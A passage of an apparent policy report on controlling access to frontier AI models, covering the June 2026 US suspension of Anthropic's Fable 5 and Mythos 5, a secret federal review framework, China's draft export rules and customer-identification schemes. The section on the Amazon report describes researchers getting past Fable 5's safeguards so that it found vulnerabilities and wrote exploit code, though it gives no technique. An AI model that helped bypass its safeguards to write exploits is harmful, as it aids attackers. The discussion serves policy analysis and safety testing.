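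This reasoning is behind a proposal by Jassi Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and other researchers, published in *Science* in February 2026, to control the data itself through a scale of "Biosecurity Data Levels". Most biological data would stay open. The strictest levels would apply to a small amount of new data that links changes in a pathogen to dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads between people. Approved researchers would use restricted data under controls that tighten with the level. The proposal looks more practical than restricting existing models, because much of the worrying data doesn't exist yet, and the experiments that produce it are expensive and happen in laboratories that already have oversight.

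IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation based in Geneva, already runs a small vetted-access scheme. Microsoft's researchers gave it the sensitive data and methods from their screening study instead of publishing them. IBBIS reviews requests and grants access in tiers according to the sensitivity of the material. This means reviewers outside the company decide who qualifies, which is not the case in OpenAI's or Anthropic's biology programme. However, managing access to the data from one paper is much less work than managing access to a popular model with thousands of users.

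The usual objection is that controls come too late because most academic tools are open, and the evidence supports it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that only 3% of 375 surveyed biological AI tools have any safeguards. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools in 2025 and put 13 in their category of greatest concern, of which eight were fully open. Nobody can recall those eight. Vetting is also impractical for a four-person university group, which has no staff to screen applicants from around the world. Scientists also lose out when they can't inspect or modify a tool, and those at poorer institutions would probably lose most.

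Controls on general-purpose models still serve a purpose when specialised tools are open. A specialised model usually needs a user who can choose it, prepare its inputs, judge its results and combine it with other software. In Anthropic's protein experiment, Mythos 5.1 did this work with open-source design and folding tools. It also made seven open biology models, including Evo 2, run up to 2.5 times as fast, using only their public source code. Anyone could download the tools, but the skill to use them was scarcer, and for now a provider can still decide who can use a model that has it.

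## The US export-control order of June 2026 and government-selected users

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the entry rules for the programmes described so far, although Anthropic shares some of its decisions with the US government. In June 2026 the government made such decisions itself. For 18 days it controlled who could use Anthropic's two newest models, first by barring every foreign national and later by approving a list of organisations. That month it also approved the first customers for a new OpenAI model. It used export-control law against Anthropic but only made a request to OpenAI. It didn't follow a published procedure in either case, because officials were still drafting one.

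### The executive order of 2 June

US government testers were examining unreleased models well before June. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, has testing agreements with developers. According to a 5 May notice from NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses CAISI, developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can assess what the model itself can do.

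President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House had postponed a ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The final version cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30. The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary procedure with these steps:

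1. The developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the developer's secrets.
3. The developer and the government together select trusted partners, organisations that receive the model before its general release.
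4. The partners get the model, and the public may get it later.

The order places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, though press accounts usually place them before public release. It does not limit how long the partners may have exclusive access to the model. A developer could therefore comply with the 30-day period and still withhold the model from everyone else for months.

Developers may skip the procedure, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the president could lawfully have created one only by relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by getting a new law from Congress. The order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so an organisation that fails to become a trusted partner has no remedy under it. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals,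 community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, but a short list of partners could easily miss them.

### Release and suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, one week into the 60 days, so officials had no agreed threshold or procedure to apply. Both products use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing with fewer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

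On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one named company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. A customer's later lawsuit, described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, alleges that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties.

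Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Providers often block countries by network address, but an address shows only a computer's approximate location, not its user's citizenship. A passport check would help, but it would still misclassify some people because the export regulations don't count US permanent residents as foreign persons. The company couldn't accept even a small error rate, because each foreign person wrongly admitted could count as an unlicensed export. A service that wrongly cleared 1% of 10 million foreign users would admit 100,000 of them. Anthropic therefore cut off every customer, including Americans.

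Many customers also reached the models through other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which advises companies affected by the order, warns that a sales platform or coding tool may send requests to a restricted model through the API and switch to the newest model automatically. So a company could have been using Fable 5 without anyone there choosing it. To separate foreign users from Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' employees, and sometimes of its customers' customers.

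Customers' access to the two models changed four times in just over three weeks:

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations that the government had approved |
| 1 July | The public | The same US organisations, with more to follow |

The partial approval of 26 June came in a second letter from Lutnick. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the letter dropped the licence requirement for named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Access now depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality, so a French engineer at an approved power company could use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic restored the model only to the approved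 group, which left out even Americans if their firms weren't on the list. Employment was far easier to check than nationality, since an employer already knows who works for it.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out if the government demanded this again. The law firm HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic had updated its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. That would let the company prepare a narrower response to another such order, but it would also mean asking many people a question unrelated to most of what they use Claude for.

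### The Amazon report

The letter gave no specific reasons, but Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its main business partners. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

Accounts differ widely on how serious the bypass was. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the demonstration it had seen found a few minor flaws that were already known. Mayer Brown, drawing on public reporting, describes a much graver worry that the bypass gave access to unrestricted cyber capabilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits.

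Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave an attacker nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the bypass, which might produce dangerous results in another test. Anthropic concluded that the bypass didn't expose any ability unique to a Mythos-class model, and that testers had found no "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their judgement is stronger evidence than the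 company's own because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, although it was Anthropic that made the judgement public.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how many more. These blocks add to those caused by Fable 5's wide safety margin.

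Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so the classifier does little to keep the demonstrated ability from an attacker. It stops people from using that technique to look for more dangerous abilities in Fable 5. Honest programmers get worse help when the system sends an ordinary debugging request to the weaker model.

### Reasons for and against the order

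The government never published a detailed case for its order. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the stated grounds as concern about technologies essential to US national security and a perceived flaw that adversaries might exploit. Officials had been worried for months that leading models could automate sophisticated cyberattacks, and Anthropic itself had done much to raise the alarm. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought the warning had scared people but had some truth in it.

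That starting point makes the order easier to understand. Only safeguards kept Fable 5's public users from using the hacking skills that had led Anthropic to restrict its Mythos models. Three days after the launch, a credible company told officials that someone had bypassed those safeguards, and officials could not yet know how broadly the technique worked. If they had waited two weeks for tests and the technique had proved serious, a foreign intelligence service could have used it in the meantime. Access to a hosted model can also be restored after a suspension, while a successful attack on a power grid may do lasting damage.

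Some people who work with export law also see it as a natural tool for governing AI models. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a leading AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal theory but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for fearing their use by foreign military-intelligence services.

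Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former chief security officer of Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press story. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed.

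Anthropic disputed the standard as well as the facts. It believes that nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that recalls one model for a narrow bypass could recall any model on the same grounds. It thinks a regulator should ask how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, a question the order left open. The company supports a government power to block unsafe releases if a law grants it and the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

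Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision entirely arbitrary because it was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold. It also found the motive unclear. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk in a dispute over military uses of its models, so singling out the company would look suspicious even if the reasons were good. A published threshold would have protected Anthropic from an arbitrary decision and the government from that suspicion.

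A ban on foreign nationals makes sense against foreign spies, but it also blocks a Canadian hospital and does not stop an American criminal who knows the same jailbreak. The Commerce Department had little choice about whom to exclude, because export law gives it no power over what Americans do with a product at home. The order became a general suspension only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals.

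A short precautionary pause seems defensible given what officials knew on the evening of 12 June, but the length of the suspension is harder to justify. Anthropic said publicly that day that GPT-5.5 and other models could do the same thing. Government testers could have checked this claim quickly, yet the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place until 30 June. Lutnick said only that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

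### Whether remote use is an export

For a court to uphold the letter, the government would have needed to show three things, all of which lawyers have questioned: that the models were items covered by export law, that letting someone use them counted as exporting them, and that it had a valid ground for requiring a licence.

Export law covers goods, software and "technology", which it defines as information necessary for developing, producing or using another item. A model's weights or source code might fit that description. Mayer Brown points out that the letter appeared, for the first time, to control the model itself, and did not identify any item that the models were necessary for developing, producing or using. The Biden administration took a more conventional approach in January 2025, when its AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the export-control list. The Trump administration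 abandoned that rule in May.

The claim about remote use matters most for structured access, because the point of hosting a model is that users never receive it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had long held that using software over the internet is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and the cloud industry relied on them. All three were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. Under the letter's reasoning, a person in Toronto who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export even though every part of the model stays on Anthropic's servers.

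BIS might defend a narrower theory, that it controls what the model writes. If Fable 5 wrote a working exploit for someone in Toronto, information would actually cross the border. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues against this theory too, because until the model answers, the exploit doesn't exist and the user has only "potential access" to it, which BIS has said is not a release of technology. The letter banned all use in advance, including requests for cooking recipes.

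Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not have that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already claims.

As grounds for requiring a licence, the letter cited two authorities:

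- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

The government's better argument rests on the 2018 act, which mentions informing a particular person that they need a licence as one kind of interim control. Congress therefore clearly expected such letters. The military-intelligence rule fits less well, because it concerns listed countries and the letter covered everyone who wasn't American. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the rule that way.

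No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled it would also seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the order went beyond what the export statutes allow.

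Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Another company that wants an answer will have to bring a new case. Anthropic had the most at stake and chose to negotiate, which got its models back faster than a lawsuit probably would have. If developers keep settling and customers lose interest once service resumes, the government can keep using the legal theory behind the order without defending it in court.

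The uncertainty affects more than chatbots. If remote use counts as an export, an American company that sells a security scanner over the internet may need licences for its foreign customers whenever BIS decides the scanner is too capable. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead add a temporary category to its public control list, with technical limits that apply to every developer. This would not settle whether remote use is an export, but companies would know before release which models were likely to be restricted.

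### GPT-5.6 Sol and its first customers

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly relented on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and limited it to a group of partners approved by the Trump administration, initially about 20. OpenAI did not name them. The company had shown officials what the model could do before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken with Lutnick two days earlier.

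OpenAI accepted this reluctantly, saying it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" and describing it as a temporary step towards wider availability within weeks. It judged that Sol was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold. But OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, saying that combining Sol with other tools might create risks it had not foreseen. Sol is now available with standard safeguards to people without special approval.

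The government cited no law for this request, and OpenAI was free to refuse. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI's closest competitor had lost its newest product overnight. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published the same day by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, considers proved its author's early-June prediction that the executive order would really establish involuntary preapproval. HSF Kramer similarly warns companies that the review may be voluntary on paper, but declining it carries a large risk when the government can impose controls at the last minute.

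OpenAI's compliance doesn't prove that it was coerced, particularly since it also wanted to go slowly. Still, a few weeks with 20 customers disrupted OpenAI's business far less than a recall after the public launch would have, so it had good reason to agree even if it thought the review pointless. The selection also offered outsiders less than OpenAI's own tiers do. A hospital that wanted Sol in June had no application form, no criteria to meet and nobody to ask why it wasn't on the list.

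### How the procedure has worked since

In July, CNBC reported that the government was taking over the choice of early users more generally. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing two unnamed people, that the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary. Quartz (2026) describes the programme as a central body with authority over which partners join a new model's rollout.

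Anthropic's later rules fit a more limited version of that report. They mention joint review with the government for Specialized Access, but not for Defense Access or Red Team Access. If that is the whole arrangement, the government helps choose the few organisations that get the most dangerous permissions, and Anthropic chooses the others itself.

The 60 days ended on 1 August. The Next Web quotes a White House official as saying that the framework was complete by the deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents. The executive order made both the benchmark and the threshold secret, though officials share the threshold with developers "as appropriate". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order did not classify the framework itself, so the White House chose to withhold it.

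Much of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people whom officials briefed at a meeting with companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, during which the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit employees' access.

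They also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Late submission lets reviewers test the safeguards that customers will get, which an early version may lack, but the developer then learns of any serious problem when its launch plans are nearly complete and a repair is most expensive. Fable 5's safeguards had gone through long testing before release and the Amazon technique still surfaced within days, so a review that ends at launch would not have prevented the June dispute. To prevent such a dispute, the government and the developer would also need to agree on what happens when someone finds a bypass after release.

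Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, connects the limits on employees with the concern that companies often use their most powerful models internally for some time before anyone else sees them, which most proposals for regulation overlook. A rule that restricts a developer's own staff for up to 30 days would begin to address this, but it could also slow the people who have to fix the problems reviewers find.

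Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed public benchmark of hacking skill could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. That risk doesn't apply to publishing the rules on who may become a trusted partner, how long a decision takes or how a company can object. Banks publish their account-opening requirements but not the patterns their fraud software looks for, and the government could likewise publish its rules while keeping the benchmark secret.

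Secrecy also favours the companies that are consulted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft before the August meeting, according to a Politico report cited by Campus Technology. Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models, according to Nolan's sources or the developers themselves. Some companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model.

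The critics come from different political camps and want different remedies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours stronger rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, called the arrangement a behind-closed-doors licensing regime and expected it to be more burdensome than President Biden's policy. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants a civilian agency to oversee leading models in public view. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House in September to publish the framework.

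It had not done so by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown: which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. This claim goes a little beyond the evidence, since nobody has shown what happens to a company that declines, but the secrecy makes it very hard to refute.

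### China's draft export controls

China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but, unlike the US order, does not cover remote access through websites, apps or APIs.

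Under the draft, a company in Hangzhou could let a customer in Brazil use a restricted model on servers in China, but it would come under the controls if it installed the same model in a Brazilian data centre. Shevlane drew a similar distinction between using a system and holding a copy of it. The rule is far easier to follow than the American one, because a company knows where it has installed its models and doesn't need to know its users' nationalities.

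China's draft is mainly meant to keep valuable technology from leaving the country, so the location of the model is a sensible test. The US order was a response to what a stranger might do with the model's answers, which does not depend on where the servers are. China's commerce ministry says it also aims to prevent misuse, but the draft would not cover a foreign criminal who uses a Chinese model through its API, leaving only the provider's own checks to prevent it.

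The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, until a final list takes effect. Anthropic, by contrast, had no advance notice in June, when the restriction took effect as soon as the letter arrived.

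## Customer identification for cloud and API accounts

In June 2026 Anthropic cut off all customers' access to two models because it could not tell which customers were foreign nationals. It vets security professionals and biologists closely, but most people use AI models through ordinary accounts, and a provider may know little about them beyond an email address and a payment card. Governments and AI companies have looked to banking for a better way to identify these customers. The law has required banks to identify their customers for decades, so there is evidence of what the checks cost and how much crime they catch.

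### How banks check their customers

Before an American bank opens a personal account, it must collect the customer's name, address, date of birth and an identification number. It then verifies enough of this information, for example against a passport or credit records, to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is.

For a company account, the bank follows FinCEN's rule on identifying beneficial owners, the people behind the company. The company must name each person who owns at least 25 percent of it and one person who controls it, such as its chief executive. A firm with four equal owners therefore names all four, while a firm with five equal owners names only the person who runs it.

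Next, the bank judges how much risk the customer poses. A teacher who receives a salary and pays rent rarely faces more than the basic checks. If a company handles a lot of cash or belongs to a chain of foreign companies, the bank asks where its money comes from and watches the account more closely. Banks call this enhanced due diligence, and it lets them spend most of their effort on a small share of customers, much as access tiers do for an AI provider.

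When a bank detects a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, it normally has 30 days to send FinCEN a suspicious activity report. The bank doesn't need proof of a crime, it must not tell the customer, and the law protects it from lawsuits over the report. Investigators can search reports from many banks and connect accounts that look harmless on their own.

Banks took these duties seriously only once regulators enforced them. Egan and Heim tell this history in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. That year, the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Banks then reported far more, and customers tried harder to avoid being reported.

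Supervision can still fail badly. Over six years, TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume outside its automated monitoring, and three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The bank had a compliance programme and government examiners throughout. In October 2024, it pleaded guilty to breaking US money-laundering law and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

### What the checks cost and what they catch

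Financial firms spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Egan and Heim take these figures from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which surveys compliance staff and sells them software, so it has some incentive to report high figures. FinCEN's planned budget for 2024 was $229 million. Even if the survey overstates the cost several times over, private firms and their customers pay for nearly all of the system.

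Governments recover very little criminal money by comparison. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Europol later estimated that EU countries ultimately confiscated about 1% of criminal profits. The Bank Policy Institute, an American banking lobby, surveyed 19 banks in 2018 and found that a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement.

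Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested identity checks directly by posing as customers and emailing more than 3,700 firms that set up companies, in 182 countries. In their 2012 results, 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. Firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens. The study did not test banks, but a bank's own check is harder when the customer is a company with hidden owners.

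Seizures are an incomplete measure, because nobody can count the criminals who stayed away from banks or found laundering more expensive. Bank reports also help with cases investigators have already opened. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020 and estimated that 72% had used them in investigations over the previous few years.

The evidence therefore supports KYC more as a source of records about suspects than as a way to stop unknown criminals in advance. Like OpenAI's later monitoring of GPT-3 developers, KYC is better suited to countering misuse such as spam and fraud than to preventing users from getting help with weapons.

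### Egan and Heim's proposal for computing providers

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and many developers rent them from cloud companies. Egan and Heim proposed that these companies run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone who rents enough computing power to train such a model. At the time, US export controls stopped Chinese firms from buying the most advanced chips, but not from renting them over the internet.

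They opposed a blanket ban on renting computing power to Chinese customers, because it could push those customers towards foreign suppliers and encourage China to build its own. Renting also gives the United States more control than selling chips does, because a cloud company can see how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be recalled.

The checks would apply above a threshold, which the government would set in total computing operations and revise regularly. A provider already bills by the chip-hour, so it can estimate the total without looking at the customer's code or data. For example, suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what outside researchers think GPT-4 took. The customer reaches the threshold after

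2 × 10²⁵ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5,000,000 seconds,

or about 58 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would come on about days 29 and 46. If the customer hadn't passed the checks by day 58, the provider would end its access.

A customer above the threshold would supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, and the names, nationalities and home addresses of its beneficial owners. It would also say in general terms why it wanted the computing power. The provider would check all this against government registries, keep watching for changes, and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile, for instance because the source of its funding was unclear or it asked for far more computing power than today's leading models need.

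The proposal's main attraction is that it would affect few people. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of developers would have crossed the threshold in 2023, and all of them could have afforded the cost of the paperwork. Contracts of that size usually involve the provider's sales team already.

Customer identification would work less well for establishing what a customer does with the chips. Running a finished model for many users can look much like training a new one, and some cloud services encrypt the customer's work so that the provider can't inspect it. A customer could also split a project among several providers, as bank customers have split large deposits to stay below a reporting threshold. Providers would have to compare records to notice this, and antitrust law may restrict such comparisons. A statute protects banks when they share suspicions about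 money laundering.

Egan and Heim focused on people who develop models and left aside the computing power needed to use one, so their threshold can't simply be applied to API accounts. Someone who asks a hosted model to write a working exploit uses a negligible amount of computing power, and a provider that identified only its largest customers would miss them. The model's capability is therefore a better basis for deciding when to check an API customer's identity than the amount the customer spends.

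### The cloud rule proposed in January 2024

The Commerce Department had been working on a broader rule since 2021. On the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed an executive order telling the department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI added a duty to report large training runs. On 29 January 2024, the department published a draft rule covering both orders, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

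The draft applied to American providers of "infrastructure as a service", which rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their choice. Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that this "expansive" definition also covered content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name services, many of which have nothing to do with training AI. The definition had no size threshold like the one Egan and Heim wanted.

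Each provider would have had to run a Customer Identification Program, a written procedure for collecting and verifying details of foreign customers and their beneficial owners. These details would have included names, addresses, the means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses customers connected from. Providers would have kept these records for two years after an account closed and certified their procedures to Commerce every year. They could have applied for an exemption from the identification rules if they ran an approved programme to deter abuse.

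Although the duty concerned foreigners, a provider would have had to ask every customer for some information to find out who was foreign.

Foreign resellers, which buy American cloud services and sell them abroad, needed separate treatment because the American company may never deal with their customers. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the draft would have extended the duties to them by requiring American providers to make sure each reseller identified its own customers, and to drop resellers that did not. Commerce has little direct power over a reseller in Singapore, but the reseller can't do business without its American supplier.

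Providers would also have had 15 days to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in training a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would have identified the customer and given the expected dates of the training run, the estimated number of operations and the customer's security practices. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model, whatever its purpose, and that Commerce would set the technical limits later. Biden's order had used 10²⁶ operations as a provisional figure, five times the threshold in the example above.

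Finally, the draft allowed Commerce to impose "special measures". If it found that a particular foreign person, or many people in a particular country, were using American cloud services for cyberattacks, it could forbid providers to serve them or set conditions on the service. The Treasury has a similar power over foreign banks. Special measures would have been more precise than the June order against Anthropic, because Commerce would first have had to make a finding about particular users or a particular country.

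Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule since. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the mandate for the reports on training runs. His own 2021 order remained a basis for the identification duties. On 26 June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report to Commerce any suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, which suggests that they still had no general duty to report. The history of the Bank Secrecy Act gives little reason to expect many voluntary reports, since a company that reports a paying customer may lose the business to a competitor that doesn't.

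### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has also tried to regulate chip rental through export law. The bill mentioned earlier would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that BIS could then issue licences for such access and penalise violations. The act would not set up an identification scheme, but a cloud company that needed a licence to serve certain foreigners would have to find out which of its customers were among them.

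The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate's banking committee. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the month before. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, supports the act, but its brief, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

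At the end of July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the bill as still moving through Congress, and there is no sign that the Senate has passed it since. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. In December, Rogelberg's *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick has continued the Biden administration's practice of letting Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in American data centres. The gap that Egan and Heim described in 2023 therefore remains, and American law still puts no general duty on cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

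### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of ordinary customers

AI companies have introduced some checks of their own. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking developers to verify their organisations before using certain advanced models through the API. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that applicants needed a government ID from a supported country. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage rules.

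The scheme has since grown to cover products and programmes as well as models. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may check a business, a person or both. A business gives its legal name, address and activities, and OpenAI may ask for a tax or registration number and compare it with official records. A person needs an original, physical ID and sometimes a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. This limit helps deter fraud because each extra account requires another person's ID.

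Applicants who fail keep the access they already had. Staff cannot override the result, as with OpenAI's cyber tiers. A developer posting on OpenAI's forum as ryanlldridge reported submitting a screen capture instead of a photo of the ID itself, then finding that the organisation could no longer apply. This is one person's account, but it shows how an honest mistake could become permanent.

Anthropic started asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* pointed out that the company had not specified which uses would trigger a check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* still refers only to "a few use cases", certain capabilities, and routine platform integrity checks. Anthropic accepts much the same documents as OpenAI. But users who run out of verification attempts can ask Anthropic's staff to review their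 case, and people whose accounts the company has closed can use a separate appeal form.

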